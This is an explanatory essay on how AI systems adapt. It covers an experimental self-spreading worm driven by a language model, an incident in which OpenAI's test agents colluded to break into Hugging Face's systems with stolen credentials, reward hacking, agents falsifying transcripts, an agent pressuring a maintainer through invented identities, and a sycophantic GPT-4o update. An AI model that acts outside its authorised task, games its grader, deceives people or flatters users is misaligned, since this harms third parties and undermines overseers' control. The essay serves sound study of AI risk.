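Determinism makes learning much easier. If a key opens a door every time, a player can learn that it works from one press. If one key opens it 80% of the time and another 60%, the player needs dozens of presses of each to be reasonably sure which is better. Much of what an agent would meet outside a game is similarly unpredictable. A customer may ignore a good offer, and a server may fail for reasons unrelated to the last command.

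The games also stay still until the AI acts, so it can think for as long as it likes, and no human opponent adapts to its moves. Mistakes do little harm, because players can often undo a move. An agent that deleted a company's records to find out what the delete command did would learn the rule just as efficiently, but with much worse results.

For the same reason, a perfect score alone is weak evidence of how dangerous a system is. Astra, like Samuel's checkers program, could not affect anything outside the game it was playing.

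### Epoch AI's test on its own work

Models do worse at ordinary office work, which lacks most of the conveniences of a game. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, tested six models on tasks taken from its own work and had its staff grade the results by hand. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that no model met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra, which scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3, averaged 65% of that standard. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, although the two models score about the same on Epoch's index of benchmark results.

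The models did best on a task about analysing a data centre, where two Claude models reached the level Epoch would expect of a contractor. In research tasks they tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and miss the most important findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people.

Epoch is a single employer with demanding standards, and it graded its own test, so the exact percentages may not carry over to other workplaces. An average of 82% of a professional researcher's standard is also far from the "rigidly fixed" programs that Motherboard described a decade ago. But the results contrast sharply with those on ARC-AGI-3, and feedback may explain much of the difference. A game shows the player when a level is complete, and every wrong prediction is visible on the next screen. A model that writes a research report gets no such signal when it has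 missed the main finding, and if it rates its own draft above the alternatives, nothing prompts it to try again.

If that is right, frozen models should adapt best to tasks that give quick, clear feedback. Breaking into a computer is often such a task, because an attacker who tries a stolen password learns immediately whether it works.

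## A computer worm that adapts to each target, and the hardware it needs

A worm is malware that copies itself from one computer to another without human action. The worms WannaCry and NotPetya could enter a machine only in ways their creators had built in. In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) tested a worm that makes a separate plan for each machine it meets. The experiment comes close to directly testing the claim about learning, because the targets were ordinary kinds of machines and only the attacking software was new.

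### The design

The worm contains a language model that another organisation released in 2025 with open weights, so anyone can download and run it. Guan and colleagues did not train the model further, and its weights did not change throughout. It can run on one graphics processor, or GPU, a chip that does many calculations at once. The GPU needs 80 gigabytes of memory, far more than a typical office computer has.

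Models of this size had done badly in earlier hacking tests. Guan and colleagues suspected that the models lacked knowledge more than reasoning. A small model might work out what was wrong with a server but not remember the exact form an attack had to take. The researchers therefore built a harness that gives the model relevant reference material, divides the job into stages and stores discoveries for later use.

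The worm examines a machine, forms a hypothesis about its weakness, tests it and uses the result to choose the next step. If it gains control, it installs a copy of itself, which looks for further targets. A machine with a strong enough GPU can also run a copy of the worm's language model. Copies of the worm on weaker machines, such as network cameras, send their queries to a stronger one. Because the model runs on the victims' computers, each new infection costs the attacker nothing.

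People supplied more of the worm's skill than this description suggests. The model often made mistakes when installing itself, so the researchers wrote software to do the installation and left the model to deal with any problems. They have withheld the details of the harness to make the worm harder to reproduce.

In several cases the worm adapted by rewriting its own program after a failed attempt, which changed neither the model's weights nor its notes. A safety switch inside the worm would therefore be useless, because the worm could remove it. Guan and colleagues put every safeguard outside the machines the worm could control.

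### Fifteen runs on a simulated company network

The researchers built a network of 33 virtual machines to resemble a company's servers, workstations and small connected devices. The machines ran several versions of Linux and Windows, and the researchers planted at least one weakness in each. Some weaknesses were published flaws in old software, while others were common mistakes such as leaving a default password in place. In each of 15 runs, they released the worm from one attacking machine and left it alone for seven days.

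| Stage | Average number of machines | Share of the 33 |
|---|---|---|
| Found the planted weakness | 31.3 | 95% |
| Gained administrator access | 23.1 | 70% |
| Started a working copy of the worm | 20.4 | 62% |

The worm broke into 23.1 of the network's 33 machines, or 70%. The paper states the share as 73.8%, which news reports repeated as "nearly three-quarters", but that figure matches 23.1 out of the 31.3 machines whose weakness the worm had found.

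The chains of copies averaged about five generations, and the longest reached seven. Only 44% of attempts to gain administrator access succeeded. In two-thirds of the failures, the model chose a suitable approach but wrote the attack code badly. Retrying made up for much of this. If every attempt had an independent 44% chance, at least one of three would succeed 1 − 0.56³ ≈ 82% of the time. In practice, some machines were much harder than others, so the worm's spread slowed as the easy ones ran out.

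Three of the machines had flaws that became public in April and May 2026, after the model's training ended. The worm gained full control of these machines in 41 of 67 attempts, or 61%. The success rate ranged from 48% on one machine (13 of 27 attempts) to 88% on another (15 of 17).

The model could not have learned about these flaws in training. It used public documents that it received while running, so this is in-context learning, as in the ARC-AGI-3 games. The researchers had to make the documents available because the network was cut off from the internet. For two of the flaws, a single document with published instructions was enough. The result is good evidence that a frozen model can apply new instructions to a real machine, but not that this model could discover such flaws itself.

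### What adaptation added

Guan and colleagues did not test a fixed worm on the same network, but their list of weaknesses allows a rough comparison. The flaw that WannaCry used appears on one of the 33 machines. A worm that relied on this flaw alone could have taken only that machine, and a single patch would have stopped it. The same patch would have closed one route for the adaptive worm but left it 32 other machines to attack.

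This comparison slightly overstates the adaptive worm's advantage, because a fixed worm can carry more than one attack, as NotPetya did, and a determined programmer could pack dozens of known attacks into one program. Such a program would still do poorly against weaknesses that take a different form on every machine, such as a badly configured website, because no ready-made attack exists for them. Averaged over machines, the adaptive worm succeeded in 55% of attempts on these weaknesses and 52% of attempts on published flaws.

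Using varied systems protects a network much less against a worm that can look for a new way into each machine than against a fixed program. The test network had several operating systems and dozens of different weaknesses, and the worm still compromised most of it within a week. Limiting which machines can reach each other should still help, but the researchers did not test this, since every machine on their network could reach every other.

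Tailoring attacks used to require people. A skilled team could study one company for weeks, but this made sense only for valuable targets. A fixed worm could attack everyone with little effort, but only in one or two ways. Guan and colleagues argue that adaptive worms remove this trade-off. Gary McGraw, who runs an AI security nonprofit, makes a similar point in Goldman (2026), *A new AI-powered computer worm*. He considers it important that the worm used a generic model, which "just sort of grinds relentlessly, looking for bugs".

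Adapting to each target made the worm slow. It queried the model hundreds of times per target, so it took about five days to reach half the network, or roughly one machine every seven hours. NotPetya spread through Merck in minutes. The gap would be smaller on a large network, where many copies could work at once, but an administrator who needed a day to react to this worm could still have saved most of the machines. Faster chips and smaller models will make such worms faster.

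### What the laboratory left out

Every machine on the test network had a deliberately planted weakness. On a real network, the worm would have to find the few machines that are vulnerable, and the experiment did not measure how well it could do this. The planted weaknesses were also of known kinds, but this matters less because most real attacks use known flaws and common mistakes.

The network had no antivirus software, no active firewall and nobody watching it. Jamieson O'Reilly, a specialist in testing companies' defences, told Goldman that such controls could dramatically change the outcome. But Guan and colleagues also chose not to hide the worm, which left obvious traces. A criminal could use the same model to look for ways of avoiding detection. The experiment therefore gives little idea of how a hidden worm would fare against a company with such defences.

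In the main runs, the worm's language model also ran on GPUs outside the network instead of on the machines it captured. All 15 runs shared a pool of 30 GPUs. The worm's copies passed their queries back, from one machine to the next, to the original attacking machine, so disconnecting that machine would have cut every copy off from the model. Guan and colleagues write that an adaptive worm has no single point whose removal would stop it, but the main runs could not test this property of the design.

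A separate test covered the missing step on the five machines intended to have GPUs. Given administrator access, the worm set up a working language model and a copy of itself in 22 of 32 attempts. It had therefore carried out each part of the cycle, but it never broke into machines and ran the model on them in the same run.

The worm had broad knowledge from its general-purpose model and a great deal of autonomy, and it adapted more than any earlier malware described here. The researchers built it to attack, but it stayed inside the laboratory and harmed nobody.

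### Machines that could host an adaptive worm

NotPetya could run on an ordinary Windows PC, and Microsoft's figures for the CrowdStrike outage imply that more than 850 million machines run Windows. The model in Guan and colleagues' worm needs a GPU that costs tens of thousands of dollars. Nvidia, the main manufacturer, does not publish how many it has sold, but its data-centre business took in about $472 billion over four years, which would be almost 16 million GPUs at $30,000 each. Guan and colleagues estimate 15 to 20 million, most of which could host the model.

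Not every infected machine needs a GPU, because weaker machines can use the GPU in a stronger one. But the worm has to keep access to at least one GPU, and five GPU machines out of 33 is probably a higher share than most offices have. O'Reilly points out that moving large model files around a network also creates unusual traffic that defenders could notice. A 60-gigabyte file would take eight minutes to send over a one-gigabit office connection. O'Reilly expects this advantage for defenders to shrink as models get smaller.

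A separate study, *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026), also reports that open-weight models can already break into simple targets and copy themselves there. The most advanced models do this substantially more often, and each generation brings models with this ability closer to running on cheaper hardware.

The AI company Anthropic looked at cheaper hardware in October. Zhou and Freeman (2026), in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, considered household devices such as smart ovens and cheap Android TV boxes. A model with 9 billion weights got a language model running on eight of the nine types of hardware they tried. Mousicos (2026), in *AI Worms*, reports a demonstration in which a program split itself among 15 Android TV boxes and used a little of each one's power.

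Such small models can do many of the steps of copying themselves but make mistakes when they have to do all of them in a row. Larger models completed the whole sequence in simplified tests. Zhou and Freeman project that small models will reach the same level by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their past rate, and that worms on household devices may be possible soon afterwards. They expect these worms to spread slowly, doubling in number every few days. Even at three days per doubling, one infected device would become about a million in 60 days if nothing slowed the spread.

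This forecast comes from a company that sells AI models and is based partly on simplified tests, but its direction is well supported. The need for expensive processors limits adaptive worms today, but it is a weak reason to expect ordinary machines to stay safe from them.

How much harm such worms would do is much less certain. GovAI, a research group on AI governance, ran a pilot survey of security experts and forecasters in 2025 for *Assessing the Risk of AI Enabled Computer Worms*. Under the assumption that advanced AI had made elite attack methods widely available, their median estimate of the chance of a worm causing at least $10 billion of damage in 2026 roughly tripled. Expected yearly damage rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars.

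These figures are opinions about a hypothetical situation. They also concern AI that helps people develop attacks, and a worm someone writes with AI's help can still be unable to adapt after its release, as NotPetya was. The survey is evidence that experts take large harm from worms seriously, but it does not show how much of that harm would come from worms that adapt.

Guan and colleagues showed that existing machines with strong GPUs, and weaker machines connected to them, can host a harmful adaptive program. This part of the claim's prediction is right, though adaptation made the worm much slower as well as harder to stop with a patch. Nobody has shown that an adaptive worm would do more total damage than a fast, fixed one.

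### How much computing does a brain do?

People who imagine today's computers running software that learns often picture a program that could learn any job as well as a person, which would make it more capable than this worm. No such program is available to measure, so researchers have used the human brain to estimate how much hardware it would need.

The best-known estimate comes from *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020), a report for the funder Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. Carlsmith, a philosopher by training, consulted more than 30 experts. The report measures computing power in floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s). One operation is an addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two numbers.

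The method to which Carlsmith gives most weight starts from the brain's synapses, the connections through which nerve cells signal to each other. It multiplies three rough quantities:

synapses × signals per synapse per second × operations needed to imitate each signal

The estimate for a brain is 10¹³ FLOP/s if it has 10¹⁴ synapses, with 0.1 signals a second per synapse and one operation per signal. With 10¹⁵ synapses, one signal a second and 100 operations per signal, it rises to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough to perform tasks as well as a brain, and gives less than a 10% chance that it takes more than 10²¹.

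The RTX 4090, a graphics card that was near the top of the range for gaming PCs in early 2023, performs about 8.3 × 10¹³ FLOP/s. For the best guess, the number of cards needed is:

10¹⁵ / (8.3 × 10¹³) ≈ 12

| Carlsmith's figure | FLOP/s | RTX 4090 cards with the same speed |
|---|---|---|
| Low end of the range | 10¹³ | 0.12 |
| Best guess | 10¹⁵ | 12 |
| High end of the range | 10¹⁷ | 1,200 |
| Less than a 10% chance of needing more | 10²¹ | 12 million |

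Data-centre chips are faster than gaming cards, especially at less precise arithmetic, so fewer would be needed. By this measure, a single gaming PC might be fast enough or might be a thousand times too slow, while a large data centre would almost certainly be fast enough.

Carlsmith warns against reading the figures as a forecast. They leave out memory and the speed at which a chip can fetch data. He also assumes that someone has already written or trained the right software, which may be very hard. Finally, he estimates how much computing would be enough, and a more efficient program might need less.

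### The case for a single gaming PC

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes thinks a good program would need much less. *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (Byrnes, 2023) gives a 75% chance that one high-end gaming PC of that year could run a human-level system at human speed. "Human-level" here means able to invent new science as well as the mathematician John von Neumann could. The estimate assumes that people know how to build such a system and have had about three years to make it more efficient, so it doesn't measure how likely anyone is to build one.

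Byrnes starts with Carlsmith's calculation and uses the lower value for two of its three quantities (10¹⁴ synapses and one operation per signal). This gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, about the speed of one RTX 4090.

Byrnes argues that the real requirement should be far lower, because this calculation is for a program that imitates the brain's parts, and the program only needs to do the brain's job. A laptop can multiply two numbers in a few steps. If it instead simulated a pocket calculator, transistor by transistor, and had the simulated calculator multiply them, it would take thousands of times as long. Byrnes compares copying nerve cells in software to simulating the calculator. A program that used the brain's learning method directly might need a hundredth of the computation, though Byrnes doesn't justify this number.

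The argument about memory is more surprising. A brain has about 100 trillion synapses, but Byrnes estimated that an adult stores no more than about 10 gigabytes of information. One reason is that a person would have to store 100 bits every second, without forgetting any, to collect that much in 25 years:

100 bits × 7.9 × 10⁸ seconds ≈ 7.9 × 10¹⁰ bits ≈ 10 gigabytes

An RTX 4090 can read 1,000 gigabytes a second from its memory, so it could read all 10 gigabytes 100 times a second. Byrnes believes this is very likely fast enough to think at human speed, since people seem to use only a small part of what they know at any moment.

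In 2024 Byrnes accepted that the limit of 10 gigabytes was shaky, partly because of Kim Peek, who had reportedly memorised about 9,000 books almost word for word. Byrnes now prefers a limit of 100 gigabytes but has kept the 75%. The change matters because the card has only 24 gigabytes of memory. A program that needed 100 gigabytes would not fit on it, and reading all of it once would take a tenth of a second.

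### Memory, training and the missing program

Several engineers and researchers replied that the amount of information in a brain is the wrong thing to count. In the comments on Byrnes's post, one computer engineer notes that processors working in parallel often need their own copies of the same information. The retina, for instance, sends signals from many points at once, so each point needs its own circuit, even if all the circuits are identical. A brain-sized network with 68 billion nerve cells, 1,000 connections per cell and one byte per connection would occupy 68 terabytes. The engineer estimates that this would take 960 data-centre GPUs and cost perhaps $50 million in all.

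Another commenter accepts that the brain may hold much less information than that, but argues that compact storage makes a network slower to run. A compact network has to use all its contents for every answer, whereas a larger one can use only a small part. On this view, a brain-like program would have to fetch about 10¹⁴ bytes a second. One RTX 4090 can fetch 10¹², so the program would need 100 cards even though one is fast enough at arithmetic.

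Byrnes answers that both calculations copy the brain's layout too closely. A nerve cell is slow and can do little, so the brain needs great numbers of them working at once, while a chip can do one operation after another very quickly. If the brain's many connections existed to save computing, the brain should get more thinking out of each operation than GPT-3, a language model from 2020. Byrnes compares the two and finds no sign of this, but the comparison depends on a guess about how much of GPT-3's work equals one human thought. The estimates of the memory needed differ by a factor of about a thousand, and nobody can settle that dispute without knowing what the program looks like.

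Training might need far more computing than running the finished program. Byrnes's *Brain-inspired AGI and the "lifetime anchor"* discusses an estimate by Ajeya Cotra, a colleague of Carlsmith's, of the computing in a human lifetime of learning. At 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for a billion seconds, or about 32 years, it comes to:

10¹⁵ × 10⁹ = 10²⁴ operations

This would have cost about $10 million in 2019 and would take one RTX 4090 about 380 years. Cotra then allows for computers learning less efficiently than brains. In the middle estimate, they need 1,000 times as many operations, which would raise the total to 10²⁷ and the cost, at 2019 prices, to $10 billion.

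Byrnes doubts that training has to take so much computation. Raising a person to age 20 takes about 20 times as much brain activity as one year of that person's work as an engineer. The writer Holden Karnofsky has put the same ratio for AI at several hundred million. Byrnes has no good explanation for the difference, but if a brain-like program came close to the human ratio, people could train one on hardware they already own.

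Expensive training does less to limit the danger from existing machines than it might seem, because once someone has paid for it, anyone with the weights can run copies. The worm's model was also expensive to train, but a copy needs only one GPU. Byrnes expects the weights of a human-level system to leak eventually, even if only a few companies can afford to train one.

The most serious objection is that the program doesn't exist yet, and Byrnes ranks this first among the reasons the estimate could be badly wrong. Researchers might overlook some principle that makes the brain efficient, make up for it with enormous amounts of computing, and build a human-level system that no gaming PC could run. At the time of Byrnes's post, the median estimate of 108 people on the forecasting site Metaculus was 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, the speed of about 3,600 RTX 4090s. Byrnes thinks many of them assumed that algorithms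 would not improve much. The forecasters also had an easier test of human-level ability in mind than Byrnes did, so the real disagreement is larger than the difference between the two estimates.

Progress since then supports Byrnes on one point, that people tend to overestimate the hardware a given ability requires. By 2026 a model on a single GPU could plan attacks on machines it had never seen, a task that earlier evaluations had put beyond models of that size, and much of the improvement came from better software around the model. We can infer little from this about the hardware needed to invent new science, because the worm mostly applied what people had already published.

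Today's largest data centres probably have enough computing power to run a human-level learner, if someone has the right program, since they have far more than even Carlsmith's highest estimate. It is unclear whether a single gaming PC could run one, and 75% confidence is too high while memory estimates differ by a factor of a thousand. The amount of hardware needed affects safety as well as cost. The owner of a data centre can switch off a dangerous program that needs a thousand GPUs in one building, but nobody could easily find and stop one that runs on any gaming PC.

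## General agents that exceeded their task: the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face

Guan and colleagues built their worm to break into other machines and kept it in a laboratory. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the live systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, although nobody had asked them to. OpenAI calls this the first known case of a group of AI agents carrying out an attack without authorisation.

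### What OpenAI had asked the agents to do

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability with 898 tasks. Each task gives an agent a program with a known flaw. The agent must write an attack that uses the flaw and prove that it works by retrieving a piece of data called a flag. The evaluation group METR investigated the incident with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that the agents were told to use only the specified flaw and warned that any other route would count as a failure.

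OpenAI ran the test in sandboxes, sealed computing environments meant to keep the agents off the internet. It left out the filters that block hacking in its products, to measure the most its models could do. From July 7 it started tens of thousands of agents, some of which could work for days. About 95% of those that later joined the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI did not plan to release and had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI offers to the public.

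Some of the tasks were impossible, which nobody had intended. The test's designers estimate that 30% to 40% of the programs cannot be broken into through the specified flaw. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, or 22%, yet these made up 93% of the tasks that agents later discussed with one another. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one:

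(0.93 / 198) ÷ (0.07 / 700) ≈ 47

### From a shared software store to another company

OpenAI had several warnings before the attack. The agents could all fetch software packages from the same internal store, and in May, during training, some began leaving notes for one another there. Late that month an internal team noticed an agent using the notes, and also noticed cases of forbidden internet access. On June 27 a monitoring tool raised an alert about agents taking the ExploitGym test, but the staff on call advised that the test did not need to stop. On July 4 the agents' traffic made the store unavailable, and investigators then found that agents had gained administrator rights over it. OpenAI blocked the route they had used, replaced the store with an empty one and resumed testing on July 7. The leaders responsible for incidents did not yet know how significant the notes were.

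By July 8 agents had reached the internet again, through a different flaw. That evening an agent with an impossible task posted a request for ideas in the new store, and other agents replied. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By July 13 about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

Within hours the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task. But they had also read a paper about the test, and in their written reasoning they assumed that an automated grader would check how they had obtained the flag. Hundreds of them spent days looking for ways to pass that check. METR's understanding is that OpenAI ran no such check, so the agents could have got full marks without this extra work.

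The agents turned to Hugging Face to look for information about the grader. On July 10 an agent found 14 working sets of Hugging Face login credentials in a public dataset and posted them for the others. Early on July 11 the same agent got a Hugging Face server to reveal internal files, and that afternoon another agent ran its own commands on the company's production systems, the ones that serve its users. More than 90% of the agents then active on the message board quickly joined in, and about 700 took part altogether.

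Early on July 12, many agents stopped at the same moment, including all 11 that METR identified as the main coordinators. METR does not know why. Hugging Face shut out the rest on July 13.

### How the companies found out

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion through a monitoring system that uses language models to separate real threats from routine alerts. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, describes how staff used AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events in hours, a job that would usually take days. The commercial models they tried first blocked the work because the records contained real attack commands, so they switched to an open-weight model running on their own machines.

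Hugging Face could tell that AI agents had carried out the attack, but it did not know whose they were or that the attack was an accident. It assumed that an attacker had either bypassed a commercial model's safeguards or used an open-weight model without any, and it reported the incident to the police.

OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on July 17 only as a customer, to ask whether its own data was safe. Two days later, an alert led OpenAI to agents that were breaking into its own research systems. Investigators found Hugging Face credentials among the files these agents had stored outside the company. Hugging Face confirmed on July 20 that it had already replaced two of those credentials after the break-in, and OpenAI disclosed its part the next day. OpenAI had taken nine days to learn that its agents were running commands on another company's machines. By comparison, CrowdStrike took 78 minutes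 to withdraw its faulty update, which visibly crashed computers.

### Damage far below the threshold

The agents ran commands on 41 of the production workers that process datasets for Hugging Face, took full control of at least one machine and downloaded four private code repositories. They also collected passwords and keys for other internal services. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* (Dubach, 2026) also lists one database and five customer datasets, which appeared to contain material related to AI tests. Hugging Face found no tampering with its public models and datasets or its published software. Both companies had to rebuild some of their systems.

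No injuries were reported, and the known damage is far below the billion-dollar threshold for large harm. ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* reports that the chief executive asked for $100 million worth of computing resources to build defences. That request doesn't measure the attack's damage, but even a loss of that size would be only a tenth of the threshold.

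The agents had enough access to do far more damage. METR describes one that had a key that would have let it restart or delete Hugging Face's machines. It mentioned "huge ethical risks" in its reasoning, and as far as METR knows it left the machines alone, though it kept using stolen credentials. A major reason the attack did little damage is that most of the agents happened to be looking for information, and destroying servers would not have helped them find it. NotPetya also gained administrator access, but its creators had designed it to destroy data.

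### What the investigators concluded

OpenAI attributes the attack to an unusual combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages that drew agents away from their assigned work. It also found that its own training had encouraged the behaviour. During training, one agent that was supposed to recreate a program copied the hidden original and received a reward, which made similar behaviour more likely later. AI researchers call this reward hacking, which means earning a reward without doing the task as intended. OpenAI's review also found that agents probed their surroundings more and more often during one of the research model's training runs.

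METR concluded that the agents recognised the attack was outside their task. "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra," one wrote, referring to Hugging Face's systems. METR found an agent that refused to take part for ethical reasons, but ethical doubts very rarely changed what agents did. Of 100 agents that joined during the busiest period, 97 gave the grader as one of their reasons for joining. Some agents ended their own runs to obtain information that only the other agents could use.

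The counts of agents and messages are more reliable than this account of their reasons. METR's team had six days at OpenAI to study about 1,300 transcripts, most of them extremely long. The team relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, to read the transcripts, and cannot rule out that the model misled them. Agents had also falsified entries in about 7% of the transcripts, apparently as small tests. Fortune (2026) points out that OpenAI limited the review to the period around the attack. The review did not cover how the behaviour arose in training or whether OpenAI's safeguards were adequate, so OpenAI's explanation of the training has had less outside scrutiny.

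Hugging Face argues that AI agents make long, complicated attacks cheaper, and that companies defending against them should have a capable model ready on their own machines before they need it.

### What breadth, autonomy and shared notes added

The agents had broad abilities, so they could change the kind of work they did. OpenAI had asked each of them to attack one program through one flaw. When that proved impossible, they read research, looked for passwords, wrote tools and divided the work among themselves. They set up a mailbox for each agent, and added digital signatures after one agent accidentally impersonated another.

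But nearly all of this was computing work. A model trained only for programming and hacking might have done it, if it could also read and write well enough to coordinate. Nothing in the published accounts suggests that the models' knowledge of other fields, such as medicine or law, made any difference.

The agents were autonomous enough to continue for days without a person approving any step. Anyone at OpenAI asked to approve a login with a stranger's password would presumably have refused. Agents sometimes asked other agents for approval. One announced a risky action, allowed about 40 seconds for objections, and went ahead when none arrived. OpenAI also found that the longer it let agents work, the more likely they were to join the message board.

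Shared notes let one agent's discovery serve all the others. The test did not train the models, so what an agent learned during the attack came from its own input and the message board. Suppose that each of 700 agents has a 1 in 500 chance of finding a certain weakness. If they work alone, one or two will probably find it and the rest will get nothing. If they share what they find, the chance that all of them can use it is:

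1 − (1 − 0.002)⁷⁰⁰ ≈ 75%

The difference grows when an attack needs several discoveries in a row. With three steps, a single agent's chance of success is 0.002³, or 8 in a billion, while the group's is about 0.75³ ≈ 42%. Real agents gain less than this because copies of the same model tend to try the same things. METR also saw wasted effort and arguments between agents, and could not tell how much of the coordination helped. But it thinks the group reached several goals that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have, even with much more time. Most of the roughly 17,600 actions that Hugging Face recorded failed, according to Fortune (2026), but one success could let hundreds of agents proceed.

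The incident also shows how learning through notes differs from learning through weights. When OpenAI replaced the software store on July 6, it erased every message in it. Agents were leaving messages again two days later, probably because training had already rewarded them for using such channels. Deleting the notes removed the agents' discoveries but not their habit of writing notes, which was in the weights. Notes can also pass between models. On July 19, agents running on a different internal model found keys and code left by the earlier agents and used them to regain administrator access to the store.

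### How often agents go beyond their task

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found similar behaviour the same month. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a hacking exercise on simulated networks, using seven models. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 actions against real people or organisations.

| Model | Runs | Runs with out-of-scope actions | Share of runs | Actions |
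|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% | 17 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0 |
| All | 122 | 10 | 8% | 19 |

In the most serious case, an agent running on Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a public software project. It invented several identities and used them to pressure the maintainer to accept the code. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

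These percentages are rough. One agent took most of the 19 actions in a sustained effort, and later agents found and reused accounts it had left behind, so the runs were not independent. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also made the task look impossible without going out of scope. That mistake doesn't fully explain the behavior, because agents also went out of scope in some runs where they had everything they needed.

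In Anthropic's searches, the rate of unauthorised access by Claude depended heavily on which transcripts were counted. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during hacking tests. Anthropic found three of them among about 141,000 transcripts of tests in which it thought Claude might have had internet access, a rate of 1 in 47,000. It then searched about 481 million transcripts of many kinds and found only the same four cases, a rate of about 1 in 120 million. The second rate is so low partly because in many of those transcripts Claude had little opportunity to attack anyone.

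In all four cases, Anthropic had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a mistake had connected it to the internet. This may excuse some, but not all, of what Claude did. When researchers edited one transcript to make it clearer that the targets were real, Mythos 5 still attacked them. Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody tells Claude to carry out a cyberattack.

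Milder cases have occurred outside hacking tests. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published in October, describes Claude using a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitting a sensitive form on a real website, accessing data that should have required a token or payment, and getting around limits on its own web tool. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic says these cases had minimal impact and were much less severe than the earlier break-ins. Southern (2026), in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, reports that Anthropic has since cut off live web access for its internal evaluations.

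The 8% rate in AISI's exercise does not mean that 8% of ordinary tasks would go wrong, because the testers had asked for hacking, removed safeguards and set very hard problems. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI added the instructions and surrounding software from its products, and agents taking ExploitGym attacked systems outside their task less than 1% as often. But ordinary use involves far more tasks than any test. If one task in a million led an agent to act outside its task, and people gave agents 50 million tasks a day, this would happen 50 times a day. The harm would depend on what those agents had permission to do.

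### General agents or poor containment?

Many security specialists see these incidents mainly as failures of containment. Elastic, which sells intrusion-detection software, calls the path into Hugging Face "familiar" and says it already has rules for detecting such behaviour. In *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Took 19 Unauthorised Actions During UK Cyber Tests*, Jungco argues that the British findings do not show that agents are inherently malicious, and recommends giving each agent only the permissions its task requires and having a person approve code changes and messages to outsiders.

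Much evidence supports this view. OpenAI had given many agents the same password for its software store, and it resumed the test days after finding that agents had taken the store over. A public dataset contained Hugging Face users' passwords. OpenAI says the monitoring it has since introduced would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. After its own incidents, Anthropic built a system that blocks attempts to escape a test and alerts a person. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports that a review of recent tests found no case of a model breaking out of the company's sandbox to reach outside systems, although models had exploited various mistakes in how staff had set it up.

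Ordinary security practice is less effective against agents that look for another way in than against a fixed program such as WannaCry. OpenAI blocked the agents' route to the internet on July 6, but the agents had found another by July 8. Hugging Face, quoted by Fortune about its own defence, said that agents can test many more paths than a human attacker and replace the failed ones faster.

The British case is even harder to blame on weak barriers, because AISI had deliberately given the agent internet access. The agent used that access to deceive people. AISI had judged the risk acceptable with earlier models and admits that it did not revisit this judgement quickly enough as models improved. An outside expert told Chan of the Associated Press that people who give an AI a goal and let it choose the method should expect it to go beyond what they intended.

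Stricter permissions would probably have kept OpenAI's agents away from Hugging Face, which supports the containment argument in this case. The argument is less reassuring for agents in general, because they need permissions to be useful. A programming agent has to install packages and read web pages, and an office assistant has to send messages. The same permissions let agents find passwords in a public dataset and write to a stranger under a false name. This is one reason some people propose limiting agents' autonomy as well as their access.

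## Changing a model after release: GPT-4o in 2025 and agents that update themselves

The agents that attacked Hugging Face used notes to pass on what they learned, while their weights stayed the same. Developers change the weights of a model already in use by releasing a new version. In April 2025 OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and had to withdraw it within days because it flattered its users.

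### How user ratings made GPT-4o too agreeable

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how such an update works. The model writes answers to a prompt, and several scoring systems, called reward signals, rate them for qualities such as correctness, safety and appeal to users. Training then makes high-scoring answers more likely. The April update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy (excessive agreement and flattery).

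The balance between the signals can decide what a model learns. Suppose a user shows the model a weak business plan. A frank answer scores 0.9 on the main signal and pleases 60% of users, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and pleases 90%. If the main signal has a weight of 0.8 and user ratings have a weight of 0.2, the frank answer wins:

- frank: 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.84
- flattering: 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.66

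With weights of 0.4 and 0.6, the frank answer scores 0.72 and the flattering one 0.78, so training would push the model towards flattery. This can happen without anyone intending it, as with a feed that learns from clicks.

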